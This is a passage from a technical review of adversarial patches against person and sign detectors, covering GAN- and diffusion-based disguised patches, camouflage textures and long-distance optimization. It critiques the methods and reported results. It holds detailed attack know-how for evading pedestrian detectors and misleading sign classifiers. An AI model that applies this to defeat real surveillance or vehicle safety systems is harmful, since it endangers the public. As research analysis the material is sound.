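$$L_{total} = L_{det} + 4\,L_{sim} + 0.5\,L_{tv}, \qquad L_{sim} = -\left(\frac{\sum P_{i,j}N_{i,j}}{\sqrt{\sum P_{i,j}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum N_{i,j}^2}}\right)^2$$

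$L_{det}$ is the detector's mean confidence in people, $L_{tv}$ is total variation, $P$ is the patch and $N$ is the picture. The fraction in brackets is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two images are proportional. A copy of the picture at half its brightness therefore scores 1, so the optimizer can darken the patch without penalty.

The similarity loss also penalises mismatches less when the picture has low contrast. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the picture has stripes of 0.4 and 0.6, a plain grey patch has a squared similarity of 0.96 to it, and the picture's negative, with light and dark swapped, has 0.85. For stripes of pure black and white, the same two kinds of patch score 0.5 and 0. Subtracting each image's mean brightness before the comparison would remove most of this effect.

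Guesmi and colleagues say they squared the similarity to slow its growth, because it otherwise improved much faster than the attack. Squaring multiplies the similarity term's gradient by twice the current similarity, so it slows progress only when the similarity is below 0.5. A patch of random noise starts at about 0.6, even against a picture that is half black and half white, because no pixel value is negative. The formula as printed therefore pulls the patch towards the picture more strongly.

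In the ablation, removing $L_{sim}$ produced a noisy, conspicuous patch that lowered mAP on YOLOv3-tiny to 2.54%. With $L_{sim}$ included, the patch lowered mAP to 6.54%, so making it resemble a dog weakened the attack by 4 percentage points. mAP is again measured against the detector's own output on clean images, so it would be 100% without a patch.

That cost depends heavily on the picture. The next table adds the results for the other two pictures that Guesmi and colleagues tried on the same detector:

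| Reference picture | mAP on YOLOv3-tiny |
|---|---|
| None (similarity loss removed) | 2.54% |
| Dog | 6.54% |
| Bike | 18.43% |
| Cat | 42.67% |

Basing the patch on a picture of a cat instead of a dog weakened it by 36 points, compared with 4 points for adding the similarity loss in the ablation. Guesmi and colleagues do not know why some pictures work better. Part of the gap could be due to chance if each score comes from a single patch. The older, undisguised patch of Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé also beat the dog patch by 10 to 17 points on four of five YOLO detectors, which suggests that 4 points is near the low end of how much a disguise weakens a patch.

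In the physical test, a participant about 3 metres from the camera moved around in the printed shirt, creased it and sometimes covered the patch by hand. The paper reports a 65% success rate. It also reports that the patch was visible in 92% of the frames in which the detector missed the wearer, but that figure depends on how long the participant kept the patch uncovered and is not a success rate. Guesmi and colleagues call the patch natural-looking but did not ask people to rate it.

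*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) adds a loss that suppresses high-frequency noise and blends the patch with clothing, but acknowledges that the result could still look more natural. It proposes disguising future patches as common patterns.

### Camouflage cloth as a disguise

Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, had already tried camouflage, a common clothing pattern. A dog's head on the front of a T-shirt looks normal but is visible from only one side, and a shirt covered in dogs' heads looks odd. Camouflage can cover a whole outfit without looking strange, so a camera can see the pattern from any side.

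Their patterns imitate digital camouflage, in which small rectangles of a few colours cluster into irregular patches. The researchers fix the set of colours and scatter control points over the fabric, each assigned to one colour. The weight of colour $i$ at position $x$ is

$$w_i(x) = \sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - b_{ij}\|}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $b_{ij}$ is the position of the colour's $j$-th control point and $\alpha$ sets how gradually its influence fades. The probability of each colour is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If the only nearby points are a green one 2 units away and a brown one 3 units away, green has a probability of 73% when $\alpha = 1$ and 99% when $\alpha = 0.2$. A random draw then gives each rectangle a single colour.

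The optimizer moves the control points, which reshapes the patches of colour, and adjusts part of the random draw. Both steps need a smooth approximation, because a rectangle that jumps from green to brown provides no gradient. The optimizer can't introduce a new colour or a gradual shade, even if that would strengthen the attack. This makes the method stricter than a similarity penalty, which a large enough gain in attack strength can outweigh.

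The pattern looks natural but is not smooth, because each rectangle has hard edges. The clusters are much larger than the rectangles. At a distance the camera should resolve only the clusters, so they probably produce most of the pattern's effect there.

To account for the movement of cloth, Hu and colleagues optimized the texture on a 3D model of a person in a T-shirt and trousers, stretching and shifting the fabric at random. They sampled a viewing angle more often if the detector was still confident from that angle. They then had clothes made from the printed fabric and reported high success rates against several detectors, including YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. People rated the clothes almost as natural as everyday ones.

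### Imitating worn and damaged signs

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) again attacks road signs, using imitated rust, fading, dirt and peeling paint. AdvCam needs a style image for each attack, but Irshad and colleagues instead trained a network on 2,272 photographs of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones to add realistic damage to any clean sign. A list of numbers called a style code determines what the damage looks like.

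The researchers keep the sign and the trained network fixed and search only over the style code. The search starts with a random code and lets each number in it vary by up to a fraction $\alpha$ of its size. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a value of 2 can move between 1.8 and 2.2. The search tries 30 codes within these limits and keeps the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence. It then widens the limits, up to $\alpha = 1.5$, until the classifier gets the sign wrong. It uses only the classifier's confidence scores, so it needs no gradients.

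Averaged over eight classifiers, the attack succeeded on 91% of images in one set of signs and 93% in another. These rates depend partly on the maximum damage allowed, which Irshad and colleagues set at a level that gave about 98% success on the test images. More damage made the attack stronger and the sign less like the original. On classifiers not used in the search, average success was 45 to 64% on the first set and 28 to 41% on the second. The 32 people surveyed found the simulated damage somewhat less realistic than photographs of real signs.

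The physical evidence consists of examples. Irshad and colleagues printed a picture of a damaged 50 speed-limit sign, photographed it indoors and outdoors, and show photographs that the classifier got wrong. They did not damage a real sign to match an optimized pattern. They describe the perturbations as emerging passively over time, but natural wear is not optimized to fool a classifier. An ordinary classifier in the same study correctly identified 90.1% of real damaged signs.

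Adding the simulated damage to the training images raised accuracy on real damaged signs to 95.4%, compared with 93.4% for training with common distortions such as blur and fog. It also raised accuracy on attacked signs from 4.6% to 50.7% on the first set and from 1.3% to 36.4% on the second.

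## Patterns drawn from image generators, 2019 to 2025

Irshad and colleagues searched a style code instead of a sign's pixels. Other groups have similarly made patches by searching the inputs of a network that generates pictures of dogs, cats or cartoon faces. Every candidate patch is an output of that network, so it should look like the pictures the network was trained to imitate, but in practice it does so only while the search stays near the kind of input used in training.

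### Optimizing a code instead of pixels

A generator $G$ is a network that turns a vector of numbers $z$, called the latent code, into an image $G(z)$. The attacker takes a generator that someone else has trained on ordinary pictures and leaves its weights unchanged. Instead of looking for the pixels that minimize the detection loss $L$, the attacker looks for the code:

$$\min_z\ L(G(z))$$

Gradient descent still works, because a generator consists of differentiable layers just as a detector does. By the chain rule,

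$$\nabla_z L = J^{\top}\,\nabla_P L$$

where $\nabla_P L$ is the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels. The matrix $J$ records how much each pixel changes when each number in the code rises slightly. It filters the gradient much as simulated blur does.

Suppose a patch has three pixels and the generator's code has one number. Raising that number by a small unit brightens the first pixel by 2, brightens the second by 1 and darkens the third by 1. Suppose each unit of brightness raises the loss by 3 in the first pixel, 0 in the second and 4 in the third. An optimizer working on pixels would darken the first and third, but the generator can't darken both at once. The gradient for the code is $2\times3 + 1\times0 - 1\times4 = 2$, so the optimizer lowers the number, which darkens the first pixel and brightens the third. This still lowers the loss, but by less than darkening both pixels would.

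BigGAN, a generator used in several of these attacks, turns a code of 120 numbers into an image with 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 pixel values. At any point in the search, the optimizer can therefore move the patch in at most 120 independent directions. Guo and colleagues' most restricted attack had about as many cosine waves to adjust, but a search with BigGAN can reach a much wider range of images because its directions change with the code, whereas the waves were fixed.

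During training, the numbers in the code come from a standard normal distribution, so about 95% of them lie between −2 and 2 and almost none lie beyond 4. Nothing in training teaches the generator to produce a realistic image from a code full of larger numbers. The optimizer will go there anyway if strange images fool the detector better. A simple remedy is to reset any number that passes a limit $\tau$ after each step:

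$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(z - \eta\,\nabla_z L,\ -\tau,\ \tau\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A small $\tau$ keeps the images realistic but leaves fewer of them to choose from, and a large $\tau$ does the opposite.

### From PS-GAN to the 2021 dog patch

The first of these attacks used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell the generator's images from real ones, while the generator learns to defeat it. "Adversarial" refers to this contest, and most GANs have nothing to do with attacks. In 2019, Liu and colleagues introduced PS-GAN, which trained a generator as part of the attack to turn a starting picture into a similar-looking adversarial sticker.

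Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, used ready-made generators instead. Their main one was a BigGAN trained on ImageNet, which takes a class label as well as a code, and they fixed the label to "dog". They also tried StyleGAN2 trained on anime faces. Their loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\big[D_{obj}^{j}\,D_{cls}^{j}\big] + 0.1\,L_{tv}$$

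The first term takes the box with the highest product of objectness and "person" probability in each of $N$ images. The second term is a total variation penalty, so even this method does not rely on the generator alone for smoothness.

The default limit was $\tau = 50$, far outside the range of values used in training, so it restricts the codes very little. The fixed class label probably does more to keep the picture looking like a dog. To study the limit, Hu and colleagues made five patches whose codes had different maximum values and asked ten people to rank them. Patches with larger maximum values looked less natural and were more effective attacks.

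The table gives mAP on photographs of pedestrians, measured against each detector's output without a patch. The last column gives results for the undisguised patch of Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé.

| Detector | Plain grey patch | Dog patch optimized on this detector | Dog patch optimized on YOLOv2 | Undisguised patch optimized on YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.66% | 12.06% | 12.06% | 2.13% |
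| YOLOv3 | 74.17% | 34.93% | 43.50% | 22.51% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.52% | 10.02% | 32.12% | 8.74% |
| YOLOv4 | 66.52% | 22.63% | 50.56% | 12.89% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.74% | 8.67% | 24.89% | 3.25% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.54% | 42.47% | 52.54% | 39.41% |

Hu and colleagues call the dog patches competitive, and they reduce detection far more than just covering part of a person does. But the undisguised patch beat them on every detector by 1 to 12 points, even though five of the six detectors were not used to design it and each dog patch in the third column was designed with direct access to the detector it was tested on. The disguise weakened the patch more in transfer than in a white-box attack. When both patches are made on YOLOv2, the gap is 10 points on YOLOv2 and averages 23 on the other five detectors. The patch made on YOLOv4-tiny left Faster R-CNN at 59.97%, hardly better than a grey square.

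Hu and colleagues argue that some loss of effectiveness is inevitable because detectors learn from huge numbers of photographs to ignore ordinary visual variation, and a patch that resembles a photograph is closer to what they ignore. That is plausible, but a search over 120 numbers would probably do worse than one over 49,152 whatever its images looked like. Their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

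In a survey, 24 people marked the patches that looked natural to them. Two dog patches were marked by 67% and 75% of people, compared with 8% for a patch by Thys and colleagues and 50% for a patch from another method that doesn't try to disguise its patches. In a second survey of 24 different people, 62.5% judged a generated dog natural, and 100% judged a photograph of a real dog natural.

For the physical test, Hu and colleagues printed the YOLOv4-tiny patch on a T-shirt at 40 by 30 cm. The wearer stood about 2 metres from a webcam beside someone in an ordinary shirt, and both moved a step in each direction. YOLOv4-tiny always detected the person in the ordinary shirt, but it detected the wearer in 24% of cases in the laboratory and the living room, 38% in a hallway, and 43 to 44% outdoors.

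*Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) adds a test in which the wearer turned. Outdoors, the detection rate rose from 51% facing the camera to 82% with body rotation. One reason may be that the printed patch was optimized without simulated rotation. But simulating more conditions did not help much. When the digital test combined rotation, shifts, creases, occlusion and blur, mAP was 63.37% for a patch trained without them and 60.44% for one trained with all of them, close to the 64.74% of an undistorted grey patch. Hu and colleagues suspect that the generator's range is too limited to include an image that withstands every change. If so, restricting the search to natural images also weakens EOT, the main tool for making patches work in print.

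### Searching without the detector's gradients

A short code has one clear advantage, which is that an attacker can search it by trial and error. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, attacked detectors using only their outputs, including confidence scores. Their method adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ to the current code, makes a patch from each of the $n$ results and measures its loss $L_i$. It then estimates the gradient as

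$$\nabla_z L \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Directions that raised the loss get more weight, so the sum points roughly uphill and the search moves the other way. No gradient passes through the detector or the generator.

On YOLOv3-tiny, the full method lowered AP to 23.2%. The same kind of search on pixels instead of codes lowered it only to 77.7%, and picking random codes without estimating a direction lowered it to 68.2%. The attack therefore needed both the small search space and the estimated direction. This matches the earlier digital attacks, in which restricting the search to low frequencies helped most when the attacker had to guess.

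Lapid and colleagues set a budget of 110,000 queries, counting one for each of 110 candidate patches in each of 1,000 rounds. They average each candidate's loss over photographs, so they may call the detector many more times than that. For their own method, they also report only the best result from eight settings on each detector. On YOLOv4-tiny, the eight results ranged from 16.3% to 33.3%.

The paper claims that its black-box attack beat the white-box attacks of Thys and Hu on both YOLOv5s and SSD, but its table shows it beating only one of them on each detector. On YOLOv5s, its patch lowered AP to 28.6%, compared with 36.1% for Hu's method and 25.6% for Thys's. On SSD, it lowered AP to 37.2%, compared with 43.7% for Thys's and 35.9% for Hu's. On a transformer-based detector, it lowered AP to 57.3%, while both white-box attacks left AP above 85%. White-box attacks use more information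 about the detector and shouldn't do that much worse, so their default settings probably did not suit this one.

Lapid and colleagues found that many of these patches became abstract when only the generator constrained them, so they limited the code to $\tau = 10$ and added a loss from an image classifier that rewards resemblance to a chosen class. In a survey of 40 people, their three patches averaged 72 out of 100 for naturalness and Hu's three averaged 60. Hu's individual scores were 25, 54 and 100, a spread much wider than the 12-point gap between the averages. Lapid and colleagues did not print any patches.

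### What diffusion models changed

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in steps. In training, noise is mixed into a picture $x_0$ to give

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0 as the step number $t$ rises to its maximum $T$. A network learns to predict the noise in $x_t$. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of what the network predicts. Latent diffusion models do this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Many of them also take a text prompt.

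Diffusion models gave patch designers higher image quality, a free choice of subject and many more numbers to adjust, but they also made gradients harder to compute. A GAN produces an image in one pass, while a diffusion model may need 50. An exact gradient requires the intermediate results of every pass, and storing them quickly fills a graphics card's memory.

*Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem by taking only three denoising steps. The method starts with an image generated from a prompt, such as a photo of a Pomeranian. In each round of optimization, it adds fresh noise up to halfway through the schedule, removes it in three large steps with the same prompt, pastes the result on people and runs the detector. It then passes the gradient back through the three steps to update the starting image.

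The halfway point is a compromise. In the formula for $x_t$, any change in the starting picture is multiplied by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, so if the noise level is too high, almost nothing of the picture is left and the gradient vanishes. Lin and colleagues found too little randomness and poorer images below about 30% of the schedule, and they recommend 40 to 60%.

Lin and colleagues' patches were stronger than Hu's dog patches on all six detectors that both groups attacked directly, by between 0.2 points on YOLOv4-tiny and 8.2 on YOLOv4. Transfer did not improve. Averaged over nine detectors, their patch made on YOLOv4-tiny left mAP at 38.35%, slightly worse than the 36.99% for Hu's patch made on the same detector. Lin and colleagues also describe their results as comparable to those of Thys and colleagues. This is hard to accept because their patch trained jointly on the detectors left an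 average mAP of 32.35%, while the older patch, made on YOLOv2 alone, left 19.86%.

Of 114 participants, 69% judged the diffusion patch natural and 14% judged Hu's natural. Hu's patches had scored 67% and 75% in their own survey. Participants in the later survey first saw examples of what counted as natural and compared the patches with better competitors, so such percentages mean little outside their own survey. On T-shirts filmed at about 2 metres, the diffusion patches produced a lower mAP than Hu's, and so a stronger attack, in two matched scenes (21% against 25%, and 27% against 33%).

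Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, trained a diffusion model on about 5,000 pictures of cats and searched its starting noise, an array of 64 × 64 × 20 numbers. They replaced the hard limit with a penalty on the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise. The standard form of this penalty is

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \log\sigma^2 - 1\right)$$

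which is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, as in training, and grows as either moves away. Their paper prints $\mu$ instead of $\mu^2$, which would reward ever more negative means. This is probably a misprint.

Searching over 81,920 numbers instead of 120 did not produce much stronger patches. In the paper's comparison with earlier methods, the cat patches were weaker than Hu's dogs on three of five detectors and 5 to 13 points weaker than the undisguised patch on all five. For YOLOv4, the paper gives two different scores for the cat patch, 26.34% and 19.34%, and the lower one would make it stronger than the dog patch. Chen and colleagues report a success rate of about 75% for patches on cardboard indoors at 2 to 3 metres, but do not define success. The detector also labelled the patch itself a cat. They count this as proof of naturalness, but it could also give the wearer away, because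 a surveillance camera would not normally detect a cat at chest height.

### AdvLogo and DiffPatch: shortcuts through the denoising steps

*AdvLogo* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that detectors get some images wrong that people recognize as, for example, a dog. Two dog images may look very different, but they become nearly the same when enough noise is added, so moving from an ordinary image to an adversarial one is easiest at the noisiest step of image generation. The method changes the starting noise and keeps the prompt fixed.

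Miao and colleagues change the noise's Fourier transform. Each Fourier coefficient depends on every position in the noise, so they argue that altering coefficients disturbs the noise's distribution less than altering positions directly. The disturbance may also be smaller because their update changes each coefficient by the same amount. Random noise has equal strength at all frequencies on average, so the altered noise still looks like noise. The finished patch can still contain any frequency, so this use of the Fourier transform does not constrain it to be smooth.

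AdvLogo also adjusts the unconditional embedding, the vector the model uses in place of a prompt. Text-guided models predict the noise with and without the prompt and exaggerate the difference, so changing the prediction made without the prompt changes the picture while the prompt stays the same. To save memory, AdvLogo approximates the gradient instead of computing it through every step. In the paper's reported results, it outperforms Hu's method and is competitive with the undisguised patch.

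*BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2024), originally called DiffPatch, starts from a picture the user supplies. It runs the denoising process backwards to find a noisy code that leads to the picture. Running the process forwards again with a text prompt drifts away from the original, so the method tunes the unconditional embedding at each step until the reconstruction is nearly perfect. The backward run stops halfway to pure noise, because small changes made at full noise grow over 50 steps and spoil the picture. Each number in the code can change by at most 0.5, which keeps the patch close to the original, and a mask allows shapes other than squares.

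Each denoising step has the form

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}\;z_t + c_t\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

where $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the large network that predicts noise, $c_t$ is a constant, and $\alpha_t$ plays the role of $\bar\alpha_t$ above. Wang and colleagues ignore the network when they compute the gradient. Each step then contributes only the square root, and over 25 steps the roots cancel in pairs:

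$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_1}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_2}}\cdots\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{24}}{\alpha_{25}}} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_{25}}}$$

The remaining factor is a single number, which barely matters because the Adam optimizer rescales the gradient. The diffusion network therefore has no influence on the direction of each update and affects the result only when the program turns the new code into a picture. In a GAN attack, by contrast, the matrix $J$ steers every update towards changes the generator can make. DiffPatch depends more on its limit and its short path to keep the patch looking natural.

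### Checking DiffPatch's claim of parity

Wang and colleagues claim that DiffPatch performs about as well as the best undisguised patches, or even better. In their main results, it had the highest success rate on all 11 detectors. However, they optimized a separate DiffPatch design for each detector, while the rival patches were made on YOLOv2 or YOLOv4-tiny. On ten of the 11 detectors, only DiffPatch was optimized directly on the model being tested.

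A fairer comparison uses only patches made on YOLOv4-tiny. One of these is T-SEA, an undisguised patch that Huang and colleagues designed in 2023 to transfer between detectors. The table gives the success rate on YOLOv4-tiny and the average over the other ten detectors, with the confidence and overlap thresholds both set to 0.5. Thys and colleagues made their patch on YOLOv2, which is not one of these eleven detectors.

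| Patch | YOLOv4-tiny | Average of ten other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPatch | 79.1% | 38.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | 78.9% | 36.3% |
| Lin and colleagues | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| T-SEA, undisguised | 56.8% | 44.1% |
| Thys and colleagues, undisguised, made on YOLOv2 | 69.0% | 38.0% |
| DiffPatch's starting picture, not optimized | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Plain grey | 30.0% | 17.7% |

On detectors it was not trained against, DiffPatch matches the 2019 patch and trails T-SEA by 6 points, though most of T-SEA's lead comes from two recent YOLO versions. On YOLOv4-tiny, its training detector, DiffPatch leads T-SEA by 22 points. But T-SEA is optimized to transfer, which makes it somewhat weaker on its own training detector. A proper test of how much the disguise weakens DiffPatch would compare it with an undisguised patch optimized only against YOLOv4-tiny, and no such patch is available.

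The size of DiffPatch's lead also depends on the measure. Across four sets of photographs, its average success rate was 17 points higher than T-SEA's, but its AP was only 4 points lower. On the pedestrian photographs, the two measures rank T-SEA and Hu's patch in opposite orders. T-SEA's success rate is 22 points lower than Hu's, but its AP is slightly better.

DiffPatch's narrow lead over Hu's patch comes from a second round of optimization, which uses the patch from the first as its starting picture. After one round, DiffPatch's success rate on YOLOv4-tiny was 75.5%, below Hu's 78.9%. The second round added 3.6 points, but an automatic score of how well the patch matches a description of the original picture fell from 77.6% to 69.4%.

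A result that Wang and colleagues don't emphasize supports the claim better. A DiffPatch design made on DETR, a transformer-based detector, averages 51% on the other ten detectors, more than a T-SEA patch made on YOLOv4-tiny. The choice of source model can evidently matter more than the disguise, though an undisguised patch made on DETR might do even better. The tables therefore show that a natural-looking patch can match some well-known undisguised ones, but they leave open whether the disguise makes a patch less effective.

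Wang and colleagues also printed nine designs on T-shirts and collected 1,131 photographs with 20 participants in places such as a cafeteria and a subway station. They report that the shirts helped wearers evade YOLOv5s. Later work along these lines includes Diff-NAT and prompt-guided patches.

### Mode collapse, starting points and subjects

Mode collapse is a failure in which a GAN produces only a few kinds of image, however its input code varies. If a generator can make only ten kinds of dog, a search over 120 numbers amounts to choosing among those ten kinds. Lin and colleagues cite mode collapse as a reason to prefer diffusion, and their example patches look more varied than earlier ones, but they don't measure variety. Chen and colleagues add that GANs are unstable to train, though this matters little to an attacker who downloads a trained generator.

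The search can also produce uneven results. The supplemental materials report three dog patches made from different starting codes, with an average mAP of 14.95% on YOLOv4-tiny. One appears to be the 8.67% patch from the main results; if so, the other two average about 18%. Many of the differences between published methods are smaller than that gap, and few papers report more than one run.

The subject of the picture also matters. On YOLOv4-tiny, Hu's peacock left mAP at 25.16%, while three anime faces from StyleGAN2 left it at 34 to 40%. StyleGAN2's 512-number code allows more freedom, but that does not guarantee a stronger patch. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a car did about as well as a dog (7.75% and 8.45%), but a princess was weaker, at 24.47% on YOLOv4 compared with 14.47% for their main patch. Perhaps a face or human figure gives the detector evidence of a person, which the attack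 must then cancel. This is only a guess, because the anime faces also came from a different generator.

Guesmi and colleagues' patch based on a picture of a cat left YOLOv3-tiny at 42.67%, making it a much weaker attack than their dog patch. Chen and colleagues' generated cats brought the same detector down to about 13.5%, so cat images can work. The weakness of the first cat patch probably came from that particular picture or from how closely the patch had to follow it.

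### Whether generated images are smooth enough to print

Training a generator on photographs does not limit it to coarse images. A BigGAN image 128 pixels wide can hold up to 64 cycles across the patch, but only about 2 stay clear at 20 metres. A generated dog has plenty of fine detail in its fur, so whether the patch still works at that distance depends on whether the detector responds to the dog's broad shapes or to its fur.

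Two digital results suggest that much of the patch's effect comes from broad shapes. When Hu and colleagues blurred a patch made without simulated blur, the detector's mAP rose only from 8.67% to 12.92%. The supplemental materials report a rise from 14.95% to 19.95% over three starting points. In another test, the patch worked better on people who filled less than a fifth of the image (AP 16.91%) than on larger ones (27.59%). A patch that relied on fine detail should have weakened as it shrank, unless faulty resizing turned the detail into false coarse patterns.

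Both results come from patches made with a total variation penalty, so they don't isolate the generator's effect. Lin, Chen and Lapid also kept the penalty. Lapid and colleagues found that increasing its weight strengthened the attack on YOLOv3-tiny, which suggests that the generator had left some unhelpful detail, though they measured this only on screen.

The stated losses for AdvLogo and DiffPatch contain no smoothness penalty, yet DiffPatch patches printed on shirts evaded a detector. A generated patch can therefore remain effective when photographed at ordinary distances without one. No group compared photographs of matching patches made with and without the penalty.

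Hu, Lin and Chen also ran their tests at 2 to 3 metres, which would hardly have penalized fine detail. At 2 metres, the camera in the earlier example would keep 82% of the contrast of a 20-cycle pattern on a patch 40 cm wide. Other groups tested such patches from further away.

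## Patterns that must work both near and far, 2022 to 2025

Naturalistic patches are much harder to make work at a distance. For *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) made a patch using the method of Hu, Kung and colleagues, whose dog patch had hidden its wearer from YOLOv4-tiny in most frames at 2 metres. They photographed people holding the new patch 3.5 to 41 metres from the camera, and YOLOv5 missed them only 19% of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable because the detectors differ, but Cheng and colleagues describe weakness at medium and long range as common to existing attacks. Many tests don't cover those ranges, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) still called 1 to 1.5 metres "moderate distances".

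Blur removes fine detail first, so restricting a pattern to coarse shapes helps. This is only a partial solution, because the coarse shapes that work at 40 metres may not work at 4 metres.

### Weighting low frequencies

*Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* tried to make a patch depend more on its low frequencies, because shrinking an image removes less of them. At each step, the program splits the patch into waves with a Fourier transform, multiplies each wave by a weight and turns the result back into an image:

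$$\hat P_{out}(f) = \theta(f)\,\hat P(f)$$

Here $\hat P(f)$ is the amount of frequency $f$ in the patch and $\theta(f)$ is its weight. The paper's printed formula applies the weights before the transform, so the transform and its inverse would cancel, but the paper's text and diagram match the version above. The optimizer adjusts the weights and the pixels together to lower the detector's scores.

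No term in the loss favours low weights for high frequencies. The weights also don't rule out any pattern unless one of them is zero, because the optimizer can offset a small $\theta(f)$ with a large $\hat P(f)$. They do change how fast each wave develops, and heavily weighted waves develop faster, as coarse ones do under simulated blur. Here, though, the optimizer learns the factors instead of taking them from the camera.

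The digital tests grouped people by their height in the image. On YOLOv3, the method raised the success rate from 83.0% to 87.2% for people shorter than 30% of the image height and from 92.5% to 96.4% for those between 30% and 60%. It made no difference for taller people. YOLOv4 and RetinaNet showed the same pattern, with gains of 3 to 6 points for small and medium figures. These rates include people the detector misses even without a patch, about 18% on YOLOv3.

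The gains are small, and the comparison gives the new method an advantage. The weights were active only for the first seven passes through the training images, and the researchers chose a different stopping point for each detector, a setting the baseline doesn't have. On two of the three detectors, the gains were larger for medium-sized figures than for small ones, which is odd if the benefit comes from the pattern surviving being shrunk.

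Keeping the weights on throughout reportedly made the patch worse than the baseline, with 77.7% success on small figures. The paper's explanation is that the weights suppressed too much detail late in training. But the four success rates for this version are within 0.01 points of those for the normal patch after JPEG compression, so one set is probably a copying error. If the result is right, a patch benefits from developing its coarse shapes first and its detail later. Cheng and colleagues arrived at a similar schedule from photographs of real prints.

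### Simulating a camera 40 metres away

Most attacks imitate distance by shrinking the patch to fit a small figure. Cheng and colleagues found that the result looks less like a real photograph as distance grows, so the optimizer fits the patch to unrealistic images. They built a converter that imitates how a close-up image would look at a chosen distance.

The converter starts with haze. Air scatters some of an object's light away and adds light from the sky, so an image $I$ at distance $d$ becomes

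$$I_d = I\,e^{-\beta d} + P_{sky}\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where $P_{sky}$ is the colour of the sky near the horizon and $\beta$ depends on the air.

The converter then applies two blurs. One averages over a circle, like the anti-aliasing filter in front of many camera sensors, and the other averages over a square, like the sensor's pixels. Both widen in proportion to the shrinkage, which avoids the false coarse patterns that a fixed-width filter creates. Last, the converter applies eight adjustments of the kind phones make automatically, such as sharpening, contrast and colour temperature.

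This gives 15 learned parameters, counting one for each adjustment. To fit them, Cheng and colleagues printed 45 images of random colours and photographed them at seven distances on five days. On nine other prints, the converter's error stayed at about 0.11 at every distance, while the error from plain shrinking rose from about 0.11 to 0.16. Neural networks trained separately for each distance showed the same rise, probably because there were too few photographs to train a large network.

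Removing the adjustments, the blurs and the haze one after another raised the average error to 0.12, then 0.13, then 0.14. By this measure, haze matters as much as blur, which is surprising at such short range. If visibility is 10 km, meaning that contrast falls to 2% over that distance, 41 metres of air reduces contrast by only 1.6%. Even at 2 km visibility, the loss is about 8%. The learned haze term may be correcting for something else that washes out a photograph, such as stray light in the lens.

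### Near and far views compete for the same coarse shapes

Using the converter, Cheng and colleagues optimized a patch for seven distances from 4 to 40 metres at once. They did this twice, from different starting patterns. One patch worked better close up and the other far away, and in digital tests the two patches averaged only 56% and 43%.

Their explanation is that a distant camera resolves only the patch's coarse shapes, while a nearby camera also resolves its fine texture. If the two views need different coarse shapes, improving one damages the other. The blur calculation shows that the two views share little detail. On a patch 50 cm wide, the earlier example's camera would keep 91% of the contrast of a 10-cycle pattern at 3.5 metres. At 41 metres, it would keep 59% of the contrast of a 2-cycle pattern and 4% for a 5-cycle pattern.

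It is less clear why the coarse shapes should differ, but a likely reason is their size in pixels. A blob a quarter as wide as the patch is about 36 pixels wide at 3.5 metres and 3 pixels wide at 41 metres. These are different features for the detector, so the same shape need not be best at both sizes.

An earlier attack used different regions of the pattern, instead of different frequencies, for near and far distances. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) designed a 60 cm poster that YOLOv3 would mistake for an object such as a stop sign. The optimizer could change the whole poster when it was small in the simulated scene, but only the centre when it was large. On a cloudy day, the poster succeeded in more than 80% of frames from straight ahead at every distance up to 25 metres. In sunshine, its success rate fell quickly beyond 15 metres, which the team attributes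 to reflections.

Cheng and colleagues give the coarse shapes to the far view and the fine texture to the near one. Optimization has two stages. The first uses mostly distant views. The second uses mostly close ones and adds a penalty for changing the coarse shapes already found:

$$\sum_b \sigma_b\,\big\|\,G_b(P_1) - G_b(P_2)\,\big\|^2$$

Here $P_1$ is the patch from the first stage, $P_2$ is the patch being optimized, and $G_b$ is a Gaussian blur. The sum runs over several blur widths, each with its own weight $\sigma_b$. Changes in fine texture add almost nothing to the sum because the blur removes them before the comparison. Close views also use smaller crops of the patch, which limits their effect on its overall layout, much as Zhao and colleagues confined close views to the centre.

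In digital tests, the full method averaged 73%. Without the smaller crops it averaged 66%, and without the two stages as well, 56%.

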